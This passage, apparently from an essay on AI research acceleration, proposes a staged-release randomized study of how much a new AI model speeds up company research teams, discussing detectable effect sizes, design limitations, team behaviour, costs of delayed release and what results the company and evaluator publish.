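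The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.4x. That is large for one new model, although METR's pilot found a 1.8x difference between two models on a single optimization task. Repeating the study for three new models and averaging the results would reduce the detectable effect to about 1.2x.

The design would miss some of AI's effects:

- Teams share code and ideas, so spillover could make the new model's benefit look smaller than it is.
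- Milestones written in advance leave out projects that people start only because the new model makes them possible. Graders could also score a random sample of unplanned work, but they would have to judge its value after seeing the results.
- Sixteen weeks is too short to see whether a change in research direction pays off, and 60 teams may produce no major breakthrough in that time.
- The result is relative to the previous model, so it doesn't give the uplift over working without AI.
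- Companies learn from each other. In Burtsev's model, two companies could each have a feedback ratio of 0.6, but if each also gained 0.5 from the other's progress, the combined ratio would be 1.1, and gains would compound across the two.

Teams will also know which model they have. Someone who expects the new model in two weeks may postpone a difficult milestone until then, which would make the new model look better than it is. The evaluator can reduce this effect by telling teams only a day ahead when they will get the new model.

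A company's most obvious reason to refuse a staged release is that some teams would have to wait for the new model. If the model raises output by 40%, releasing it in stages over weeks 5 to 16 loses about 14% of the research the company could have done in those weeks by giving it to everyone at once. Few companies would accept that in a close race. The loss is much smaller if some teams would have to wait anyway, because of security checks or a shortage of chips to run the model. Two-week stages would halve the delay, but scores over such short periods would be noisier.

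The milestones would also reveal the company's research plans to the evaluator. A large effect could push the company over a threshold in its own safety policy or require it to tell investors. The company and the evaluator should therefore agree before the draw to publish the estimated effect, its interval and the number of teams, whatever the result. Anthropic said it made its redactions in November to avoid showing competitors what was driving the speedup, and these figures wouldn't reveal that.
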